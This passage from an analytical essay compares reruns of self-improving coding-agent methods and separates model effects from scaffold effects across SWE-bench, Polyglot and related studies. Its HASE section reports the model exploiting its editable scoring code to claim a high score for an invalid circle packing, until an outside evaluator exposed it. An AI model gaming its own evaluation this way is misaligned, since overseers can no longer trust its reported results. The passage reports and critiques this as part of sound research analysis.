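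With a ceiling of 84%, the Mendel seed agent could gain at most about 16 points, and the run gained 10. This comparison is rough because the 60 tasks are not a random sample and may contain more or fewer faulty tests than the full set.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it in almost any scaffold that lets it edit a file. The seed agent and the evolved agent then both solve the task, which raises the starting score and adds nothing to the gain. Newer models may have been trained on more of the benchmark, because more copies of its tasks and solutions were public when companies trained them. Older models were trained on some of it too, as OpenAI had already warned in 2024, and outsiders can't measure how much each model has memorized.

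The Mendel experimenters write that overlap with training data limits what their scores show about real-world competence. Wang and colleagues added their test on SWE-bench-Live because of the same concern, but it doesn't measure contamination, because they changed the model along with the tasks.

### The reruns

Wang and colleagues reran the Darwin method alongside their own. The Mendel paper reran the Huxley method but included the Darwin method only in a simulation. The simulation uses no language model, so it doesn't count as a rerun. It represents each agent as a string of 100 traits, some of them wrong, and compares three ways of spending a fixed budget, assuming that an ordinary edit repairs a wrong trait with a probability of 25%.

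The table compares the reruns with the original results. The Polyglot scores in both later papers correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59, so one of the 60 tasks is probably missing from those results. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Method | Who ran it | Tasks | Solving model | Seed | Best | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | original | 200 SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
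| Darwin | Wang and colleagues | 60 of those 200 | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 | 22% |
| Huxley | Wang and colleagues | same 60 | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 | 28% |
| Huxley | Mendel experimenters | same 60 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.0 | 16% |
| Huxley | Mendel experimenters | same 60 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 33.3% | 40.0% | 6.7 | 10% |
| Darwin | original | 50 Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 | 28% |
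| Darwin | Wang and colleagues | 59 Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% | 27.1% | 6.8 | 9% |
| Huxley | Wang and colleagues | same 59 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% | 30.5% | 10.2 | 13% |
| Huxley | Mendel experimenters | same 59 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 77.9% | 27.1 | 55% |

The Darwin method gained less in the rerun on both benchmarks, 13.3 points instead of 30 and 6.8 instead of 24. The smaller room for improvement explains part of the first drop. Removing 37.5% of the failures from a 40.0% start would have given 22.5 points, so room accounts for 7.5 of the 16.7 points lost. Several other things changed as well:

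- **The editor.** GPT-5 wrote the edits on SWE-bench, and a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote them on Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had written them in both original runs.
- **The budget.** Wang and colleagues gave each method 800 task attempts. About 41 agents qualified for the archive in the original SWE-bench run, which at 60 tasks each makes some 2,460 attempts, not counting the longer tests.
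- **The tasks.** The SWE-bench rerun used the 60 tasks from the first two stages of the original evaluation, not all 200.
- **The code.** Wang and colleagues added a time limit of one hour per agent run and a limit on the length of the exchange with the model.

Cutting the search to a third of its original length kept the total cost of the experiments, which covered three methods, to about $5,000, compared with an estimated $22,000 for the single original run. But it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the missing gain is due to the newer model and how much to the shorter search.

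Chance could also account for much of the difference between the two gains. The rerun's gain on 60 tasks was 13.3 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 31 if results aren't paired by task. The original gain was 16.7 points larger, and the interval for that difference is about −3 to 36. So these two runs don't establish that the method works less well with the newer models.

The rerun's best score may also be partly luck, since Wang and colleagues picked the Darwin method's final agent by its average score. Their 800 attempts are enough to test about 13 agents on all 60 tasks. If 13 agents were equally good, the highest score among them would on average overstate that agent's ability by up to 10 points.

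Comparisons within Wang and colleagues' experiment are much more reliable, because the methods had the same seed agent, models, tasks and budget. On SWE-bench, the Huxley agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks and the Darwin agent 32. A third method, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, solved 30, although errors had stopped it after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, the three solved 18, 16 and 15 of 59 tasks, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, but a lead of two tasks is well within the noise. They differed more clearly in speed. The Huxley run on SWE-bench needed 517 hours of allocated processor time and the Darwin run 1,231.

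### One method on several models

The Huxley rows show that a method's reported gain can depend heavily on the base model. On the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, the method gained 16.7 points with GPT-5 mini, 6.7 with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 5.0 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The largest gain was more than three times the smallest, so a reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how much the method helps with other models.

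Here too, the runs differ in more than their base models. Both Qwen models wrote their own edits, while GPT-5 wrote the edits for GPT-5 mini. The Mendel experimenters also allowed only about eight task attempts per agent, a quarter as many as Wang and colleagues did.

A lower starting score didn't consistently bring a larger gain. Qwen3-Coder-Next started 35 points below Qwen3.6 and gained one more task with the Huxley method, but with the Mendel method it gained five tasks to Qwen3.6's six. On Polyglot, the model with the higher starting score gained more, contrary to the ceiling argument. Qwen3-Coder-30B started at 20.3% and gained 10.2 points, while Qwen3.6 started at 50.8% and gained 27.1 with a quarter of the attempts. A scaffold can only fix failures that the model would avoid with better support, and a weak model may have few of those.

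The Mendel experimenters argue that Qwen3-Coder-Next, the larger of their two models and a coding specialist, did poorly because a model has to work out why its scaffold failed before it can repair it, which takes general reasoning more than coding skill. Qwen3.6 does score higher on reasoning tests, such as 86.0 against 74.5 on GPQA and 90.7 against 70.2 on a maths competition from February 2025. The explanation is plausible, but these runs hardly support it. The final Mendel agents scored 78.3% with Qwen3.6 and 41.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a gap of 22 tasks, but the seed agents were already 21 tasks apart, so only one task of the gap arose during self-improvement. To test the explanation, the experimenters could let each model edit scaffolds for the same third model and compare the results.

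A seed score also depends on more than the base model. Wang and colleagues ran two seed agents on GPT-5 mini. The one in the table had a shell, a file editor and an hour per task, and it scored 40.0% on 60 tasks. The one in their larger experiment had a shell but no editor, and five hours per task, and it scored 53.2% on all 500 tasks. The longer time limit and the different tasks are the easier explanations for the 13-point gap, but removing the editor may also have helped. Anyone comparing GPT-5 mini seed scores across papers would need to know which of these seeds was used.

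### A control in which nothing improves

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* varied the model and the improvement machinery in one experiment, which the reruns could not do. Its system keeps the base model frozen while changing the scaffold and the choice of short strategy instructions in the prompt, and it records every version of the scaffold. A statistical gate accepts a change only if the evidence for it stays convincing however often the system checks. Sengupta, who designed the system, notes that such a gate can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. If the model fails a task the same way every time, the gate has nothing better to select, so the system also searches through small edits and tests them with checks that the model writes from the bug report.

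The experiment used 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks: 27 from the plotting library Matplotlib, 24 from Django and one from Flask. Each model attempted each task once as a bare agent with at most ten steps, and once with the full system.

| Base model | Bare agent | Full system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 31B | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 34 | 6 |

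Moving from the weakest model to the strongest added 10 tasks to the bare agent's score and 12 to the full system's. Switching from the bare agent to the full system added only 3.75 on average, so the paper calls the base model the dominant effect. The size of that effect depends on which models are compared, and four frontier models would show a smaller one. The paper also calls the effect free of confounds, which is a slight overstatement. Gemma ran in a compressed form, GPT-5.4 mini ran at low reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off, so each row shows a model in one particular setting.

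The differences in the last column combine the effects of the improvement algorithms and of the extra scaffolding that the full system puts around the agent. To separate the two, Sengupta ran GPT-5.5 with the scaffolding and strategy instructions in place but every improvement algorithm disabled. This *no-op control* solved 29 tasks, one more than the bare agent, which leaves five tasks of the full system's gain for the algorithms. Sengupta measured GLM 5.2's gain of four tasks against the same kind of control.

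The five-task gain credited to the algorithms is smaller than the seven-task difference between two runs of the same configuration. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* also tested the algorithms one at a time on GPT-5.5, and the run with only the gate for scaffold edits solved 36 tasks, more than the full system. According to the event log, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent had worked in the same configuration as the control, which had solved 29. Averaging the two runs puts the control at 32.5 tasks and cuts the full system's lead to 1.5.

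Sengupta rightly reports the 36 as a lucky draw, but by the same logic the 29 may be an unlucky one. The full system showed a gain on all four models in the table, so the gain probably isn't pure chance. The size of the gain is unknown until someone repeats the runs.

Improvement runs that edit an agent's code could use this control. A team would run the whole search with edits that change only a comment, then return the best-scoring copy as usual. Any gain would come from noise and selection, and the team could subtract it from the real run's gain. The log check takes even less work, since the team only has to count the accepted edits before crediting them with a higher score.

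### Leaderboards with a fixed scaffold

The bare-agent column above is a small leaderboard that fixes one simple scaffold and varies the model. The SWE-bench team does this on a larger scale with mini-SWE-agent. Such a leaderboard measures the model effect for one scaffold, M(h) in the earlier notation, while an improvement run measures the scaffold gain for one model. Neither measures the interaction between model and scaffold, but together they can make two runs from different years easier to compare.

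Suppose a paper reports that its agent rose from 40% to 55% with a new model. If mini-SWE-agent scores 56% with that model on the same tasks, the improved agent has only caught up with a simple public one. If mini-SWE-agent scores 42%, the improved agent has something that the simple one lacks. The seed score can't distinguish these cases, because researchers design their own seed agents and can make them as weak as they like. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison. The evolved agent from their larger experiment scored 61.4%, beating the best human-made agent with GPT-5 mini on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the time, although they caution that both kinds of agent may overfit the benchmark.

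A fixed scaffold doesn't remove contamination, which raises the scores of any model that has memorised the tasks. The scaffold can also favour models that learned to work through a shell. Scores aren't comparable if the scaffold changes, as it did between versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent, so a paper should name the version used. It should also report results from running that version on the paper's own tasks, because a leaderboard's average over 500 tasks may not match the score on 60.

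### Models that providers have retired

The cleanest way to compare an old run with a new one would be to repeat both on the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine originally used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic retired from its own API in October 2025. It retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used in the transfer tests, in February 2026. Cloud companies that resell a model can keep it somewhat longer, so an exact repeat depends on one of them still offering it. The Polyglot run has the same problem because Claude wrote the edits to the agent's code, although o3-mini solved the tasks.

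Researchers can still make the comparison in one direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is public, so someone could run its 2025 winner and its seed agent on GPT-5 mini, with the 60 tasks and time limit that Wang and colleagues used. If the 2025 winner scored above 53.3%, the rerun probably found a weaker scaffold than the original run did. Testing a 2026 scaffold on the 2024 model would require the 2024 model, which has been retired.

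Runs on open-weight models will be easier to repeat in later years. The Mendel experimenters ran their Qwen models on their own graphics processors, so others can download the same weights and repeat the search. Wang and colleagues' Polyglot editor was a compressed copy of an open model, so repeating that run would require compressing the model in the same way.

### Anthropic's speed-up figures

The same difficulty arises in company reports outside the research on self-editing agents. Anthropic measures how much Claude can speed up code that trains an AI model. It reports a speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

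A speed-up is measured relative to the code the model started from, so the figures for Opus 4 and Mythos Preview are comparable only if both models started from the same code and ran it on the same hardware. The difference can be attributed to the models alone only if the time allowance and scaffold were also the same. Unlike a benchmark score, a speed-up isn't capped at 100%, so it leaves more room to measure improvement in later models. But much of the early gain on slow code tends to come from a few obvious fixes, so a speed-up of 52 times doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is 17 times as good an engineer as Opus 4.

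Anthropic reports each figure for a particular model, so the series records how successive models did on one kind of task. Claude edits training code here, not its own scaffold, and the faster code doesn't make the Claude that wrote it more capable. The code could help Anthropic train a successor, which would be a slower and less direct kind of self-improvement than a scaffold rewrite. To find out how much the tools contributed, Anthropic would have to run Opus 4 in the 2026 set-up or Mythos Preview in the 2025 one. Either run would fill a third cell of the four-cell grid and directly measure the effect of changing the model within one fixed scaffold.

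## Systems that change the model and the scaffold together

Some systems published in 2026 train the base model's weights and rewrite the scaffold in the same run. The model changes slightly between the first task and the last, so every such run includes a model swap by design. To interpret the final score, a reader has to know how much each change added and whether the trained model still does well outside the scaffold it trained in.

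### One round of SIA

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a system that improves an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two other agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, do the improving. A run goes like this:

1. The Meta-Agent reads a description of the task and any example code, then writes the first scaffold, with a prompt, a loop for calling tools and code that extracts the answer.
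2. gpt-oss-120b attempts the tasks in this scaffold, while the system records every prompt, response, tool call and score.
3. The Feedback-Agent reads the scaffold's code, the full record and the scores, and chooses between a scaffold update and a weight update.
4. For a scaffold update, it writes a report on what went wrong and a new version of the scaffold. The weights stay as they are.
5. For a weight update, it picks a reinforcement-learning method, which makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The scaffold stays as it is.
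6. The agent attempts the tasks again, and the loop repeats until the step budget runs out.

The training leaves gpt-oss-120b's original weights unchanged and adjusts a *LoRA adapter*, a much smaller set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The run doesn't train the Claude model, so the agents making the improvements are no better at making them by the end.

The Feedback-Agent can alternate between rewriting the scaffold and training the model, but in all three published experiments it rewrote the scaffold until the score stopped rising and then switched to training.

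### What the SIA scores separate

In the first experiment, LawBench, the agent picks the right charge, out of 191, in Chinese criminal cases. In TriMul, it writes a fast GPU program for one step of protein-structure prediction. In the denoising task, it fills in missing values in measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, untrained weights | After training | Gain from scaffold | Gain from training |
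|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 36.5 | 20.1 |
| TriMul | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 0.015 | 1.355 |
| Denoising | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.193 | 0.048 |

The scaffold accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on LawBench, four fifths on denoising and almost nothing on TriMul. But this split measures the scaffold's contribution before the weights are trained. Hebbar and colleagues never trained the weights in the first scaffold, so the split in the other order is unknown.

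The LawBench gain from training has a more serious problem. Hebbar and colleagues call the 913 test cases held out, but they also describe the training attempts as scripts that ran against the test split. The 70.1% is therefore a score on cases that had guided the training, and some of the 20.1-point gain may be overfitting to those cases. *SIA-W* (2026), a conference abstract on the same kind of system and the same three fields, reports a 16-point LawBench gain from training.

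On the other two tasks, training seems to have helped a lot in finding the solutions, but it is debatable whether the agent needs the trained weights to use them. After the first weight update on denoising, the agent added two lines of code that round its estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional count of molecules. Hebbar and colleagues point out that the scaffold search had never found this step, but one sentence in the prompt could now pass it on to the untrained model. The TriMul result is a GPU program, which runs without any language model.

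Hebbar and colleagues also warn that the scaffold updates and weight updates both optimize for the same fixed scoring program. The scaffold adapts to the current weights and the weights then adapt to that scaffold, so the pair may score well but fail if either part changes. A transfer test in each direction would check this, but they didn't run one.

### HASE: one small model does both jobs

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system in which a single Qwen3-8B model solves the tasks and edits its own scaffold, without a stronger outside model. While working on a task, the model can either submit an answer or open and rewrite files such as its prompt or the code that retrieves examples.

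At first, an edit affects only the attempt in which the model made it. The reward depends on the answer the model then submits, so an edit raises the reward only by improving that answer. Training uses these rewards to update the weights throughout. At the end of each phase, a fixed program with no language model in it tests the most promising edits and makes the best one permanent.

The model can also edit the parts of HASE's scaffold that score its answers. In a circle-packing experiment, the initial scoring code didn't check whether circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model exploited this and got a score of 35.46 for a packing whose correct score was zero. An outside evaluator, which the model can't edit, revealed the error, and the model then repaired the scoring code in two steps. Its final valid score was 2.636. A score curve from a run like this can jump because the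 weights, the scaffold or the scoring changed, so old solutions need to be rescored after the scoring code is repaired, much as old agents need to be retested after a model swap.

The paper tests the effect of training in one experiment, where the system must place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With frozen weights, the system repaired its scoring code, but its valid score levelled off at 0.0219. With training, it reached 0.0361, 65% higher. Each figure comes from one run, and the two runs could have ended with different scaffolds, so the gap may not be due to the trained weights alone.

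The paper's best-known comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new scaffold from that of the new weights. On a test of 212 symptom descriptions, Qwen3-8B named the right disease 59.4% of the time with a simple five-example prompt and 87.0% after HASE changed both, a rise of 27.6 points. The final score is about the same as the 86.8% that gpt-oss-120b scored in a scaffold from Meta-Harness, which used Claude Code to write the edits. Separating the two effects would require the untrained Qwen3-8B's score in the new scaffold. That may not need a new experiment, because an appendix describes the end-of-phase review as running candidate scaffolds on the untrained model, but Luo, Huang and colleagues don't publish those scores.

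### CoTrace: the weights and the scaffold take turns

*CoTrace* separates the two changes more carefully, making one in each half of a round. In the first half, the weights stay fixed while a stronger model reads the agent's failures and proposes two waves of five scaffolds. The best one runs on 102 fixed tasks from Tmax, a collection of command-line jobs with automatic tests, and replaces the old scaffold if it newly solves more tasks than it newly fails. In the second half, the scaffold stays fixed while the experimenters train the weights, and the trained model has to pass the same test.

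Qwen3.5-9B was trained in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate the agent's own successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks in the current scaffold and learned from which attempts succeeded.

| Run | Tasks solved at the start | At the end | Gained by scaffold changes | Gained by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold changes only | 77 | 81 | 4 | none tried |
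| Supervised, attempts from all candidate scaffolds | 77 | 86 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised, attempts from the adopted scaffold | 78 | 88 | 4 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78 | 90 | 5 | 7 |

The second and third rows suggest that a model learns its scaffold along with the task. Training on 149 to 308 successful attempts per round, many from scaffolds that the run then rejected, never produced an acceptable model. Training on 30 to 50 attempts from the adopted scaffold produced one in two of five tries. The training sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of attempts per task, so the scaffold may not fully explain the difference in results.

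The split between training gains and scaffold gains also depends on the model. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, supervised training added no tasks and scaffold changes added four. With reinforcement learning, all 12 added tasks came from training.

The experimenters tested the first accepted training update and the first accepted scaffold change in the supervised run separately and together. The original model solved 78 tasks in the original scaffold. Either change alone raised that to 82, and both together raised it to 86. Each change added four tasks with or without the other, so the interaction is zero and the order of the changes doesn't matter here. But the reported noise in a single evaluation is about two tasks in either direction, which gives the interaction an error of about four tasks, as large as either gain. The experimenters also used three of the four scores to decide which changes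 to accept, so the gains are probably a little too high.

### The trained weights in other scaffolds

The experimenters then tested the trained models on benchmarks that the run had not used. With the hand-written scaffold the runs started from, the untrained model solved an average of 18.7 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 over three trials. The supervised model solved 18.3, and the reinforcement-learning model solved about one more than the untrained model.

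The paper contrasts this with gains of 10 and 12 tasks on Tmax, but those totals include the effect of the scaffold changes. Training alone had added six and seven tasks out of 102. The same rate would add five or six out of 89, but even that smaller gain didn't appear.

The paper attributes the poor result to the unfamiliar scaffold. I think the new tasks are a more likely cause, because the first accepted supervised update was trained in this same starting scaffold and gained four Tmax tasks there.

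 The test changed the tasks and the scaffold together, so it can't settle the matter.

The evidence from SWE-bench Lite is stronger because each model ran on the same 300 tasks in two scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, which none of the models had trained in. The other was the scaffold paired with that model in the CoTrace experiments.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Its own paired scaffold | Difference |
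|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% | 2.6 |
| Supervised | 24.7% | 35.0% | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% | 4.3 |

The choice of scaffold affected the supervised model four times as much as the untrained one. In mini-SWE-agent, supervised training lowered the model's score by 10 points. Most of the drop came from the attempts mentioned earlier that produced no patch, which were far rarer in the paired scaffold. mini-SWE-agent expects exactly one command per turn, inside a particular marker, and the supervised model failed to follow this format in 57 attempts, compared with 15 for the reinforcement-learning model.

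The paper concludes that a substantial part of the gain comes from the pair of model and scaffold, not from the weights alone. The supervised results support this, but even in its own scaffold the supervised model scored 2.3 points below the untrained pair, so on this benchmark the right scaffold mostly repaired harm done by the training.

The reinforcement-learning model beat the untrained model in both columns, which suggests that it transfers better than the supervised one, but its leads of 2.0 and 3.7 points are within the noise for 300 tasks. Its training prompt also required a written thought followed by exactly one shell command, which is close to the format mini-SWE-agent requires. That familiarity may have helped it in mini-SWE-agent, and reinforcement learning in a very different format might have transferred as badly as supervised training did.

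### The reverse transfer test

The reverse of a cross-model transfer test moves both the untrained and trained models to a new scaffold. It compares the model effect, M(h), in the scaffold used for training with the model effect in a scaffold the model has never seen. This test requires the untrained model's score in the new scaffold, just as the usual test requires the seed agent's score.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, built software that translates messages between a coding agent's scaffold and its model, so that any model can run in an unmodified scaffold, even Claude Code, which normally calls only Anthropic's models. They first tested models that other groups had trained. Two of these had been trained on attempts recorded in OpenHands. The table gives their SWE-bench Verified scores, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets.

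| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (−10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the dependence on the scaffold, because the trained models' scores vary more between scaffolds than the untrained models' scores do. Nebius's gains are consistent with this, since they shrink from 24.5 points to 6.4. SWE-Lego fits this conclusion less well. It gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands because the untrained model did so badly there, even though the trained model's score was also 15 points lower. It collapsed in OpenCode because OpenCode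 couldn't read the format of its tool calls. The trained models' OpenHands scores come from their developers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gaps.

Thangarajah and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts that a stronger model, GLM-4.7, had made in Claude Code 2.0.76. Each attempt began with a plan. They suspected that models fail when the scaffold changes largely because each scaffold organises planning differently, and hoped that learning to plan would carry over to new scaffolds.

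| Scaffold | Planning step | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (used in training) | no | 42.8% | 52.8% | 10.0 |
| | yes | 48.2% | 55.8% | 7.6 |
| Claude Code 2.1.73 (newer) | no | not given | 54.6% | unknown |
| | yes | not given | 57.2% | unknown |
| OpenCode | no | 46.0% | 47.6% | 1.6 |
| | yes | 47.4% | 49.4% | 2.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | no | 35.4% | 39.2% | 3.8 |
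| | yes | 37.2% | 42.4% | 5.2 |

The paper's headline gains are larger, at 3.4 points for OpenCode and 7.0 for mini-SWE-agent, but they come from comparing the trained model with a planning step to the untrained model without one. The planning step is a scaffold change that also helps the untrained model, so the last column is a fairer measure of the effect of training.

By that measure, the trained model kept between a sixth and two thirds of its gain in the two unfamiliar scaffolds. Without pairing, the standard error of each gain is about three points, so neither OpenCode gain can be distinguished from zero. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that a model that had merely memorised Claude Code's conventions would have got worse in other scaffolds. But the 576 training attempts were also examples of successful bug fixing, which could help a little in any scaffold. They acknowledge that their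 design doesn't separate the two explanations.

The model scored highest with the newer version of Claude Code as its scaffold, where the paper reports a gain of 14.4 points. That gain is measured against the untrained model's score in the older version, so if the update also helped the untrained model, the gain from training is smaller. The scores do show that the trained model did no worse after the update, which matters to anyone who uses a scaffold that updates itself.

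### Which cells the papers fill

In the first four rows below, the two scaffolds are the starting one and the evolved one. In the DCAS rows, they are the scaffold used for training and another one, and neither has a planning step.

| Experiment | Untrained, first scaffold | Untrained, second scaffold | Trained, first scaffold | Trained, second scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, LawBench | 13.5% | 50.0% | not given | 70.1% |
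| HASE, disease names | 59.4% (simple prompt) | not given | not given | 87.0% |
| HASE, 11 points in a triangle | not given | 0.0219 | not given | 0.0361 |
| CoTrace, 102 Tmax tasks | 78 | 82 | 82 | 86 |
| DCAS, OpenCode | 42.8% | 46.0% | 52.8% | 47.6% |
| DCAS, mini-SWE-agent | 42.8% | 35.4% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| DCAS, newer Claude Code | 42.8% | not given | 52.8% | 54.6% |

Neither SIA nor HASE reports the trained model's score in the starting scaffold, so nobody can tell whether the new weights depend on the new scaffold. Getting that score would take little extra work, since the trained model and the starting scaffold already exist.

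### What "the agent improved itself" means here

When the model is frozen, an improvement run produces code and text that a team can reuse with a newer model. A run that also trains the weights produces an adapter or a new set of weights that works only with the model it came from. If a team replaced gpt-oss-120b in SIA's LawBench agent, it could keep the scaffold but would lose the training, which supplied 20.1 of the 56.6 points gained. A cross-model test of such an agent covers only the scaffold's part of the gain. Testing the weights' part requires keeping the weights and changing the scaffold.

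The systems also differ in how literally the agent improves "itself". Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs every change to SIA's agent, and a stronger model proposes CoTrace's scaffolds. DCAS does not claim self-improvement, since researchers chose the training data and another model produced it. HASE comes closest to literal self-improvement because the model that writes the edits is also the one being trained. In principle, training could make it better at editing as well as solving tasks, whereas a frozen model can improve at these only through its scaffold.

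Luo, Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B made about 1.1 edits per attempt in the first phase and about 2.4 in later ones, but the number of edits doesn't show whether the edits got better. Running the editing test proposed earlier for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with the untrained and the trained Qwen3-8B as the editors, would show that.
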